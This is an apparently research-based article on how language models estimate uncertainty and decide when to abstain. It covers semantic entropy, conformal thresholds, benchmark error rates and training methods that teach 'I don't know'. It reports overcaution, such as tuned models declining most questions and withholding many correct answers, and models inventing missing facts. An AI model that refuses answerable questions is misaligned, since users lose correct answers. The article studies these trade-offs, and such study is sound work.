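To test the measures on other questions, they estimated p* from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia together with the question's keywords. For the *Frozen* question, this gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. They then measured how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is again guessing. Over six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the results were:

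| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA, several answers | AmbigQA, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement between models has the same weakness because one model may always say Paris and another always say Lyon.

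However, the low scores don't necessarily mean wrong answers. By this definition, a model that outputs "Elsa" 99% of the time has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 because it outputs "Anna" too rarely, even though it never produces a wrong answer. An abstention rule needs to predict wrong answers, and a model can do that well without matching the frequencies in Wikipedia.

Experiments that grade correctness also find a decline, though a less extreme one. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score is no better than random at choosing which answers to reject and 1 if it always rejects the worst answers first. For Qwen3 14B, a predictor based on semantic entropy reached 0.64 on TriviaQA but 0.42 on AmbigQA, which includes many questions with several readings.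 One example is the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, which could mean an anagram or dyslexia.

They then trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous each question is and combined it with the entropy score. This raised the ratio to 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.51 on AmbigQA. The predicted chance of error fell from 74% to almost zero on a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, for which both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers.

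But ambiguity may not explain the whole improvement. The classifier gave the Pac-Man question an ambiguity of only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for an unambiguous question about the lines in a sonnet. The true labels also helped less than the classifier's estimates, so the estimates probably contain other information about errors. For these two datasets, the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report scores, which may make the gains look larger than they are.

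### Repeating the question with an earlier answer inserted

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, proposed iterative prompting to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The idea is that a model which knows the possible answers won't be swayed by seeing one of them in the prompt, while a model that is guessing will tend to copy it. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe it, the score compares the probabilities of sequences of answers with what they would be if the answers were independent. For two answers, it works as follows:

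1. Ask the question and record the probability of each answer.
2. Insert one of these answers into the prompt, ask the question again and record how the probabilities change. Do this for each answer.
3. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given the first. This gives the joint distribution over pairs.
4. Work out how often each answer comes first and how often it comes second, and multiply these probabilities. This gives the distribution that the pairs would have if the first answer had no influence.
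5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A high value means that the inserted answer changed the model's response.

Suppose a model splits evenly between Paris and Lyon and continues to do so whichever city appears in the prompt. All four pairs have probability 0.25, with or without influence, so the score is 0. For sotorasib, suppose the model also splits evenly at first but repeats the inserted answer 90% of the time. The two matching pairs then have probability 0.45 each and the other two have 0.05 each. Without influence, all four would have 0.25. The score is

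2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.37

A threshold of 0.2 would block the drug answer and allow the city, which no threshold on semantic entropy can do.

The method depends on how models respond to answers in a prompt. Tomov and colleagues consider its assumptions unrealistic, citing research on what models do when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. A model may adopt a false statement from the prompt even if it has learned the correct answer. It may also avoid repeating an answer. If it always answers Lyon when the prompt contains Paris, and Paris when the prompt contains Lyon, the score is 0.69, although it has learned about both cities. The method also can't detect consistent errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a score of 0.

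The method did little better than semantic entropy, if at all, in the experiment by Tomov and colleagues. It did much worse in the one by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, where the rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B was 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA.

### Agreement on underspecified coding tasks

Models can give consistent answers to an unclear request. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B. They sampled up to ten programs for each task and ran them on the same inputs. Programs whose outputs matched on every input counted as having the same meaning, even if their code differed.

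One task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as integers, decimals and text. The models repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the task's tests require the largest integer. The description supports either reading, and the agreement between samples does not reveal the problem.

On the original tasks, all samples agreed on a wrong program for at least about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, at least 10% in MBPP and up to 32% in LiveCodeBench. Richter and Papadakis then used versions of the MBPP descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Samples disagreed more on average, as expected, but the share of tasks where they all agreed on a wrong program also rose, to between 23% and 55%. People had introduced these flaws deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often real requests cause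 the problem.

More samples help only a little. For GPT-4.1 mini on the original MBPP tasks, going from 10 to 25 samples reduced these errors from 11.1% to 8.5%. A reading that the model produces 1% of the time would need about 300 samples per task to have a 95% chance of appearing. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) proposes sampling from several models instead, since they often make different mistakes.

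### Asking for clarification or giving several answers

Declining is often the wrong response to an ambiguous question. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) match each source of uncertainty to a different response. If the model lacks knowledge, it should decline or look up the answer. If several answers are right, it can give one or more of them. If the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means.

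They built 539 sets of three related questions to compare these cases. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another has several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks needed information. The three models they tested, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, were right on 65–69% of the single-answer questions and 71–77% of those with several answers. When information was missing, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered instead of asking for clarification.

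No uncertainty score was best in every case. Scores that combine agreement with token probabilities did best on questions with one right answer. When several answers were right, some scores based only on token probabilities did better than those based on agreement. Confidence levels written out in the models' responses worked well for detecting unclear questions, especially with the largest model, but helped little when several answers were right.

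A model can also use semantic entropy to decide when to ask a clarifying question, but this misses cases where the samples agree. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1 mini on ambiguous MBPP tasks. Whenever the model's programs behaved differently from one another, it asked a question, and another language model that knew the intended program answered as the user. The share of correct programs rose from 36% to 51%, still below the 76% on the original descriptions.

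On 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything, because all its samples agreed. When it did ask, its questions sometimes missed the main misunderstanding, because it based them on differences between the samples. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists. *CLAIM* (2026) uses disagreement among several models to decide when to ask, which should catch more cases where each model settles on a different reading.

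Giving several answers works for the question about French cities, where "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" is a correct reply. It is riskier for the question about sotorasib, where "KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D" presents a wrong answer as equally good. The system could check each candidate separately, since "Paris is in France" and "Lyon is in France" can both have a probability near 1, while the two claims about sotorasib can't both be right. But the weak results for stated confidence on questions with several answers suggest that current models may not judge each candidate reliably.

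## What an abstention threshold costs in correct answers: simulations and released models

Even if a program groups a model's answers perfectly by meaning, so that differences in wording no longer affect the confidence score, a threshold on that score will still withhold correct answers. An answer in which the model has 60% confidence is usually right, but a cautious threshold rejects it. The number of correct answers lost depends on where the operator sets the threshold and how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

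### The threshold rule

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a version of the earlier scoring scheme built around a required confidence t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t, and declining earns 0. If an answer has a chance c of being right, its average score is

c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t = c − t

Answering therefore beats declining exactly when c is greater than t. Dividing all three scores by 1 − t gives the earlier scheme with p = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

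If a calibrated score gives the model's main answer a confidence of 60% on each of 100 questions, about 60 of the answers are right and 40 are wrong. They all have the same confidence, so a threshold has to treat them alike. At t = 0.75 the system declines all 100, which avoids 40 errors and loses 60 right answers. Declining is the better choice here, because answering would have scored 60 × 0.25 − 40 × 0.75, or −15. At t = 0.5 answering would score +10.

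### The case for penalizing errors

For any set of calibrated scores, no other rule does better on average, because each answered question adds c − t to the expected total and this rule answers only the questions where that is positive, and all of them. The 60 right answers are also worth less than they seem, because the person asking can't tell them apart from the 40 wrong ones. If a wrong drug target does a laboratory three times as much harm as a right one does good, the laboratory is better off with none of the 100 answers. Someone preparing for a pub quiz can set a lower threshold and keep them.

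*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about benchmarks. Tests that don't penalize errors reward guessing, so the paper argues for explicit penalties that can make admitting uncertainty the better choice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests without such penalties reinforce overconfidence during the later stages of training. On a plain accuracy test, the 100 answers above earn 60 points if the system gives them and none if it declines, so installing a sensible filter lowers a developer's ranking.

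The rule still loses correct answers. It only ensures that, at the chosen t, the errors avoided outweigh that loss. If the score does a poor job of separating correct answers from wrong ones, even an optimal rule can lose a great many correct answers.

### A threshold applied to a real model

The experiment by Terven and colleagues includes a filter of this kind. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, gave one short answer to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The model then judged whether each answer was true, and the researchers used 500 other graded questions to convert these judgments into calibrated probabilities. This score doesn't measure how much the phrasing varies, so wording entropy doesn't cause its errors. Its AUROC was 0.78, almost the same as the average for semantic entropy in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

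At a threshold of 0.65, the filter released answers to 40.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong, leaving about 31 right answers per 100 questions. A far more permissive, uncalibrated version of the filter released an average of 46 right answers per 100 questions from the same set. The calibrated filter therefore withheld at least 15 right answers per 100 questions, or about a third of those available.

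At a threshold of 0.85, it released two answers out of 2,000. Both were right, but so were more than 900 of the withheld answers. Withholding them was still correct under the scoring rule, because the score almost never identified an answer as 85% likely to be right. A separately trained scorer with an AUROC of 0.85 released answers to 20.9% of the questions at the same threshold, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. It still withheld more than half of the right answers.

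The researchers graded by exact matching, which rejects some correct answers. A person reviewed 150 responses, with help from ChatGPT, and judged that 40 of them were correct but had been marked wrong. So the true number of correct answers withheld is probably higher.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

An operator may want a guarantee on errors instead of an estimate. Conformal abstention provides one by choosing the threshold from graded questions. The general method works as follows:

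1. Collect n graded questions of the kind the system will face, and choose a maximum error rate α.
2. For each possible threshold, count the questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. Call this number e.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which (e + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than α.

With 500 graded questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 errors. The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5% on average. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have been one of the graded ones.

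As Terven and colleagues point out, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers released. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. The guarantee also sets no minimum number of correct answers, so a system that declines every question satisfies it.

Exchangeability can fail when users ask different questions from those used for calibration. Terven and colleagues didn't test conformal abstention, but they applied their TriviaQA filter to 500 questions from Natural Questions without recalibrating it. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter let through answers to 21.2% of the questions, and exact matching marked 63.2% of those answers wrong. Strict grading probably explains part of that figure, but a score above 0.65 clearly no longer meant a 65% chance of being right.

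### The utility tax

Yona and colleagues call the loss of correct answers needed to reach a target error rate the "utility tax". To estimate its size, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. The confidence scores came from two overlapping distributions: Beta(1.8, 1.0) for right answers, which leans towards 1, and Beta(1.0, 1.3) for wrong ones, which leans towards 0. The researchers chose these shapes to resemble the confidence profiles that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining loss of correct answers came from the overlap and not from miscalibration.

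With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers. This is because removing four fifths of the wrong answers takes a threshold of about 0.71 on the original scale, and only 46% of right answers score above that. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. After the filter, about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain per 100 questions, so 12% of the answers users see are still wrong. To cut that to 5% with the same two distributions, the system would have to discard far more of its right answers, about 97%. The 97% figure depends heavily on the exact shape of the distributions near the top of the scale, which the simulation assumes.

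The 52% is less sensitive to shape. If the scores of right and wrong answers instead follow two bell curves of equal width, removing four fifths of the errors costs 52% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and 27% at 0.85, nearly the same as in the simulation. The bell curves also give a rough cost for the AUROCs reported in earlier experiments:

| Score | AUROC | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
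| Discrete semantic entropy, full sentences (Aichberger and colleagues) | 0.61 | 67% |
| String entropy, length-normalized (Farquhar and colleagues) | 0.69 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues) | 0.79 | 38% |
| Top of the usual published range | 0.85 | 27% |
| Hypothetical better score | 0.95 | 7% |

On these assumptions, replacing string entropy with semantic entropy in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues would remove wording from the score and reduce the share of correct answers lost from 55% to 38%.

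In practice, semantic entropy can do worse than a bell curve suggests because many questions have an entropy of exactly zero. A wrong answer has zero entropy when the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. If more than a fifth of a model's errors are of this kind, a threshold can remove four fifths of the errors only by declining every question.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that the overlap is inherently hard to remove. In their view, models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at separating what they know from what they don't. They acknowledge the opposing view that networks already represent whether a statement is true, and that researchers only need better ways to read that representation. They doubt that one such representation covers the whole range of obscure facts, because classifiers trained to find it often fail on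 new kinds of questions.

However, part of the evidence for the conjecture is old. The cited AUROCs come from models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and those tested by Farquhar and colleagues. Newer models might be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Four error rates for the same answers

Released models decline some questions without any external filter, and benchmarks record how often. The results are easy to misread because "error rate" and "hallucination rate" can have several denominators. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30:

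| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 60% |
| Errors per question, as in the simulation | wrong / all questions | 10% |
| Errors among answers, or selective risk | wrong / (right + wrong) | 14% |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | wrong / all questions not answered correctly | 25% |

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified combine accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right (60/70 here) into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. For C right answers and A attempts on N questions, the F-score equals 2C/(N + A), or 0.71 in this example. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. An attempt therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score, or 35% here. Since the F-score can't exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it is never above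 50%.

Yona and colleagues plotted published SimpleQA Verified results by the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted answers that were correct. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. Those that declined more often were more reliable when they answered, but they got fewer questions right overall. No model came close to scoring high on both measures.

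Comparing different models in this way doesn't prove that any of them declined questions they would have answered correctly. A model can have low accuracy for that reason or because it can answer fewer questions correctly. Telling the two apart requires a second run in which the same model has to guess, as with Epoch AI's instruction described earlier.

The Refusal Index, which also uses two runs, is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A model that declines often and one that declines rarely can have the same index, so it measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline, not how many correct answers it withholds.

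### Questions with no right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that nobody should answer directly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by taking ordinary ones and deleting everything before the final question.

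Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. They count a reply as abstention if it expresses doubt, points out missing information or answers only part of the question, even if it never says "I don't know". A small Llama model classified the replies and matched human judgment 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on one set of medical cases. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. Two models with additional reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes invented the missing facts. Higher accuracy was associated with better abstention on the incomplete mathematics problems but worse abstention on questions about recent events.

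This supports part of the conjecture, since the models didn't get better at recognizing their limits as they became more capable. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and detecting that a question omits a dog's weight is different from detecting that one's own knowledge of a protein is unreliable. The benchmark also provides little evidence about correct answers lost to abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so they focused on recall and mostly measured how often models answered when they should have abstained.

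### What the newest models show

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main measure is the net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Each error therefore carries a 1-point penalty, which is equivalent to an abstention threshold of 50%.

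When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which reports these figures, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That can't be correct, because 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions the model didn't get right, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions, which is consistent with its reported net score of 13.

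The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of questions and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% at its medium reasoning setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the rate as 4.2% but treats it as a share of all questions. It also calls the model unreleased, although *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) had reported its general release three days earlier.

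Carbon's accuracy can be narrowed down from the other results. Voss reports that its rate was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of questions right. Its accuracy also can't be above about 66%, because its net score would then beat the 64 that puts a third setting of Claude Fable 5.2 in third place. The models compare as follows, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers |
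|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (older questions) | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–66 | 1–2 | 33–53 | 4% | 2–5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a high hallucination rate partly because it gets so many questions right. If a model answers 50 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the declined questions, the rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes no more errors. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate at launch than Google's previous model, Argon, and the same effect may explain part of the difference.

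A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If a model with that rate got only 5% of questions right, it would give more wrong answers than right ones.

With this denominator, a penalty meant to discourage guessing can also lower a model's score for answering correctly. In its overall intelligence ranking, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 declined questions gets 10.04 points from these two parts. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, it would get 10.00.

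The newest results weaken the conjecture that a model can't combine high accuracy with few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 gets far more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro did and far fewer wrong, on a set without the easiest questions. Greater knowledge could explain most of that improvement. Carbon is stronger evidence that a model can get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gets roughly half to two thirds of the questions right while at most 5% of its answers are wrong.

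Suppose Carbon would have got 79% right if it had answered every question, matching the highest accuracy on the test. With the bell curves used above, its choice of which questions to decline would then require an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on its actual accuracy. That is at or above the top of the range Yona and colleagues found in earlier research. If Carbon would have got 90% right, an AUROC as low as 0.70 could be enough, and it would be withholding between about a quarter and half of its right answers.

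The trade-off also remains, since no model gives both the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 gives 13 to 34 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 10 more wrong ones. By the threshold rule, Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone whose required confidence is below a certain cutoff, and Carbon is better above it. The cutoff is between 55% and 78%, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

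Carbon's low error rate may come with the loss of many right answers, because it doesn't answer a third to half of the questions. An evaluator could find out by instructing it to guess on those questions and grading the guesses. If few were right, Carbon would have come close to separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, at least on this benchmark. If many were right, its abstentions would be suppressing correct answers, which is the utility tax described in the simulation.

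## Training experiments: teaching models to say "I don't know"

Researchers can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of leaving it unchanged and filtering its answers. They must then decide which training questions should get that reply. If a program decides by comparing wording, the model learns to withhold correct answers.

### Refusal-aware tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In refusal-aware tuning, which teaches abstention despite its name, researchers build those examples from the model's own results:

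1. Ask the model every question in a training set and grade its replies.
2. If it was right, keep the question with its answer.
3. If it was wrong, replace the answer with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The best-known version, R-Tuning, asks each question once. Others sample several replies and require a minimum share to be right.

The trained models decline to answer too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which accuracy fell by more than a third on two datasets, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

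Zhu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows the capitals of Chad and Mali but not the capital of Niger. Its hidden states for the three questions are nearly the same, so training it to say "I don't know" about Niger also makes it more likely to say so about Chad and Mali. The researchers found many oppositely labeled pairs of questions whose hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.97.

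The second cause is that labels go out of date. Fine-tuning can make a model better at questions it used to get wrong, but the examples still train it to decline them. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability of the right option rose at least slightly for 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA the share was only 12% to 23%, so outdated labels may matter less for free-form questions.

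Their remedy, CRaFT, is more selective about both kinds of example. It samples ten answers to each question and measures certainty by the average similarity of their embeddings, the meaning-based measure described earlier. It keeps the correctly answered questions with the highest certainty and assigns "I don't know" to the wrongly answered ones with the lowest. It also fine-tunes the model briefly beforehand and drops any wrongly answered question on which the model improves.

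For Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA, the results were:

| Training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no "I don't know" labels | 55.0% | 38.1% | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 19.0% | 27.5% |
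| CRaFT with the certainty measure only | 49.1% | 18.0% | 22.3% | 41.6% |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-abstention, but across two models and four datasets it gave fewer right answers than plain refusal-aware tuning in seven of eight comparisons. It did better on their combined score because it also gave fewer wrong answers. For each wrong answer, that score subtracts the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2 points for Llama 3 on TriviaQA. Per 100 questions, the certainty measure alone recovered four or five right answers but added 5 wrong ones on TriviaQA and 16 on Natural Questions.

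Abstention seems to explain only part of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning (second row) led to 12 fewer right answers per 100 on TriviaQA and 19 fewer on Natural Questions, more than half the drop from refusal-aware tuning in each case.

An experiment in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with R-Tuning on factual questions, using "I don't know" as the target answer only where all 256 sampled answers were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the trained model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. But fine-tuning on answers without reasoning or "I don't know" labels also cut GSM8K accuracy, to 16.3%. Training on the model's own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", kept accuracy at 79.5%.

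### How wording gets into the labels

Step 1 of the recipe needs a grader. For free-form questions, Zhu and colleagues used exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as the reference. A correct answer that is worded differently becomes an example of something the model should decline. Wording therefore causes over-abstention here even though the method doesn't compute entropy.

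*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how often exact match fails. Two people judged the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, the open version of Natural Questions, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Refusal-aware tuning based on the exact-match grades would have replaced 87% of its answers with "I don't know", even though about two thirds of those answers were correct according to the human judges.

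The error was smaller for systems built to copy short phrases from documents, such as DPR, which went from 45.9% to 58.8%. More than half of the failures were equivalent wordings, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Others were different answers that were also right. The reference list for an earlier name of Beijing had "Peking" but not "Jicheng".

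Later audits found errors in the same direction:

- The hand review by Terven and colleagues mentioned earlier found no errors in the other direction. It confirmed all 64 answers that exact match had accepted.
- *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined answers to questions about images. A language model judged 28–48% of the official "errors" on one dataset, ST-VQA, to be acceptable, but at most 4% on a set of chart questions.
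- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that its own matching program mainly failed by rejecting correct answers in wordings missing from its list. It warns that each wording added to such a list is also a new way for a wrong answer to pass.

Language models usually grade answers better than string matching does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), reviewers checked 214 answers that matched no listed string and confirmed the grading model's decision on 210. But a lenient grader can leave invented answers in the training data. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, used as a grader, accepted 30 long answers that people had rejected and that contained unsupported claims, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

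In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made four models more likely to decline unanswerable questions by rewriting just 2.5% of the replies in a fine-tuning set as abstentions. They chose the examples they expected to have the most influence. Rewriting random examples did less, so scattered grading errors would probably have a weaker effect too.

### Choosing the labels by entropy

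A trainer can avoid using reference answers by assigning "I don't know" to the questions on which the model's own answers vary most. One version of R-Tuning measures that variation with string entropy. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) compared string entropy with semantic entropy in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, the most direct test of how variation in wording affects training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions at a time from standard datasets, with ten samples per question, and tried nine entropy thresholds.

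They scored each trained model by its distance from a perfect one. If r is the share of questions answered right and w the share answered wrong, the distance is

√((w² + (1 − r)²)/2)

It is 0 for a model that answers everything correctly, 0.71 for one that always declines and 1 for one that is always wrong. The averages on new questions from the training datasets were:

| How the "I don't know" labels were chosen | Full sentences | Short answers |
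|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Wrong answers | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| String entropy | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama 3 70B | 0.364 | 0.428 |

With short answers, training with string entropy improved the model almost as much as training with semantic entropy. With full-sentence answers, it left the model far worse than it was without training. Variation in wording explains this drop well. Ten differently worded sentences have a string entropy of 2.30 even when they all mean the same thing. The highest threshold in the experiment was 2.25, so every question whose ten answers were all worded differently got the label "I don't know".

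Semantic entropy improved the score on sentences only slightly, from 0.380 to 0.364 (lower is better), and with the weaker grouping program it made the model worse. The experiment also used only one model and a light form of fine-tuning. The results are good evidence against using string entropy to label long answers, but weaker evidence that semantic entropy is worth the extra effort.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

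Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline without a fixed list of questions it should decline. The model samples several replies to a question, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward, declining has no advantage over guessing. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

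Suppose the model gives eight replies to a question: four right, two wrong and two "I don't know". The average reward is (4 − 2)/8, or 0.25, so training makes right answers more likely and declining less likely. With two right, four wrong and two declined, the average is −0.25, and training makes both right answers and declining more likely. Training therefore encourages declining only when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones. Because these averages are updated as the model learns, this method avoids the outdated labels of refusal-aware tuning.

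The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining earns −1, like a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Declining earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Declining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
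| TruthRL with a simple rule-based grader | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model and less than half as many wrong ones. The model in the second row is a fairer baseline, since it had the same training without an incentive to decline. Compared with that model, TruthRL gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Averaged over four datasets, it gave 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones.

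In every row but the last, a language model graded answers during training. For the last row, Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead, and the trained model declined almost every question. The reward calculation predicts this if the rules reject valid wordings, because right answers then earn −1 and declining earns more.

### Raising the penalty for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers in a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. With a 1-point penalty, wrong answers fell below 2%, but right answers fell to 77.5% and the model declined to answer 19.5% of the puzzles.

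Many of those abstentions were unnecessary. The researchers gave the same model each declined puzzle again until it answered, up to 64 attempts in all. With these retries, it got 92.5% of all the puzzles right and declined 0.5%. About 15 of the 19 extra answers per 100 puzzles were right.

When trained with a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle. This was a training failure rather than a sensible response to the penalty, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with the penalty of 20, while declining everything earns 0.

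On harder problems from the MATH dataset, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% |

The first step loses one right answer for every five errors it avoids. The second loses about 25 right answers to avoid 3.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

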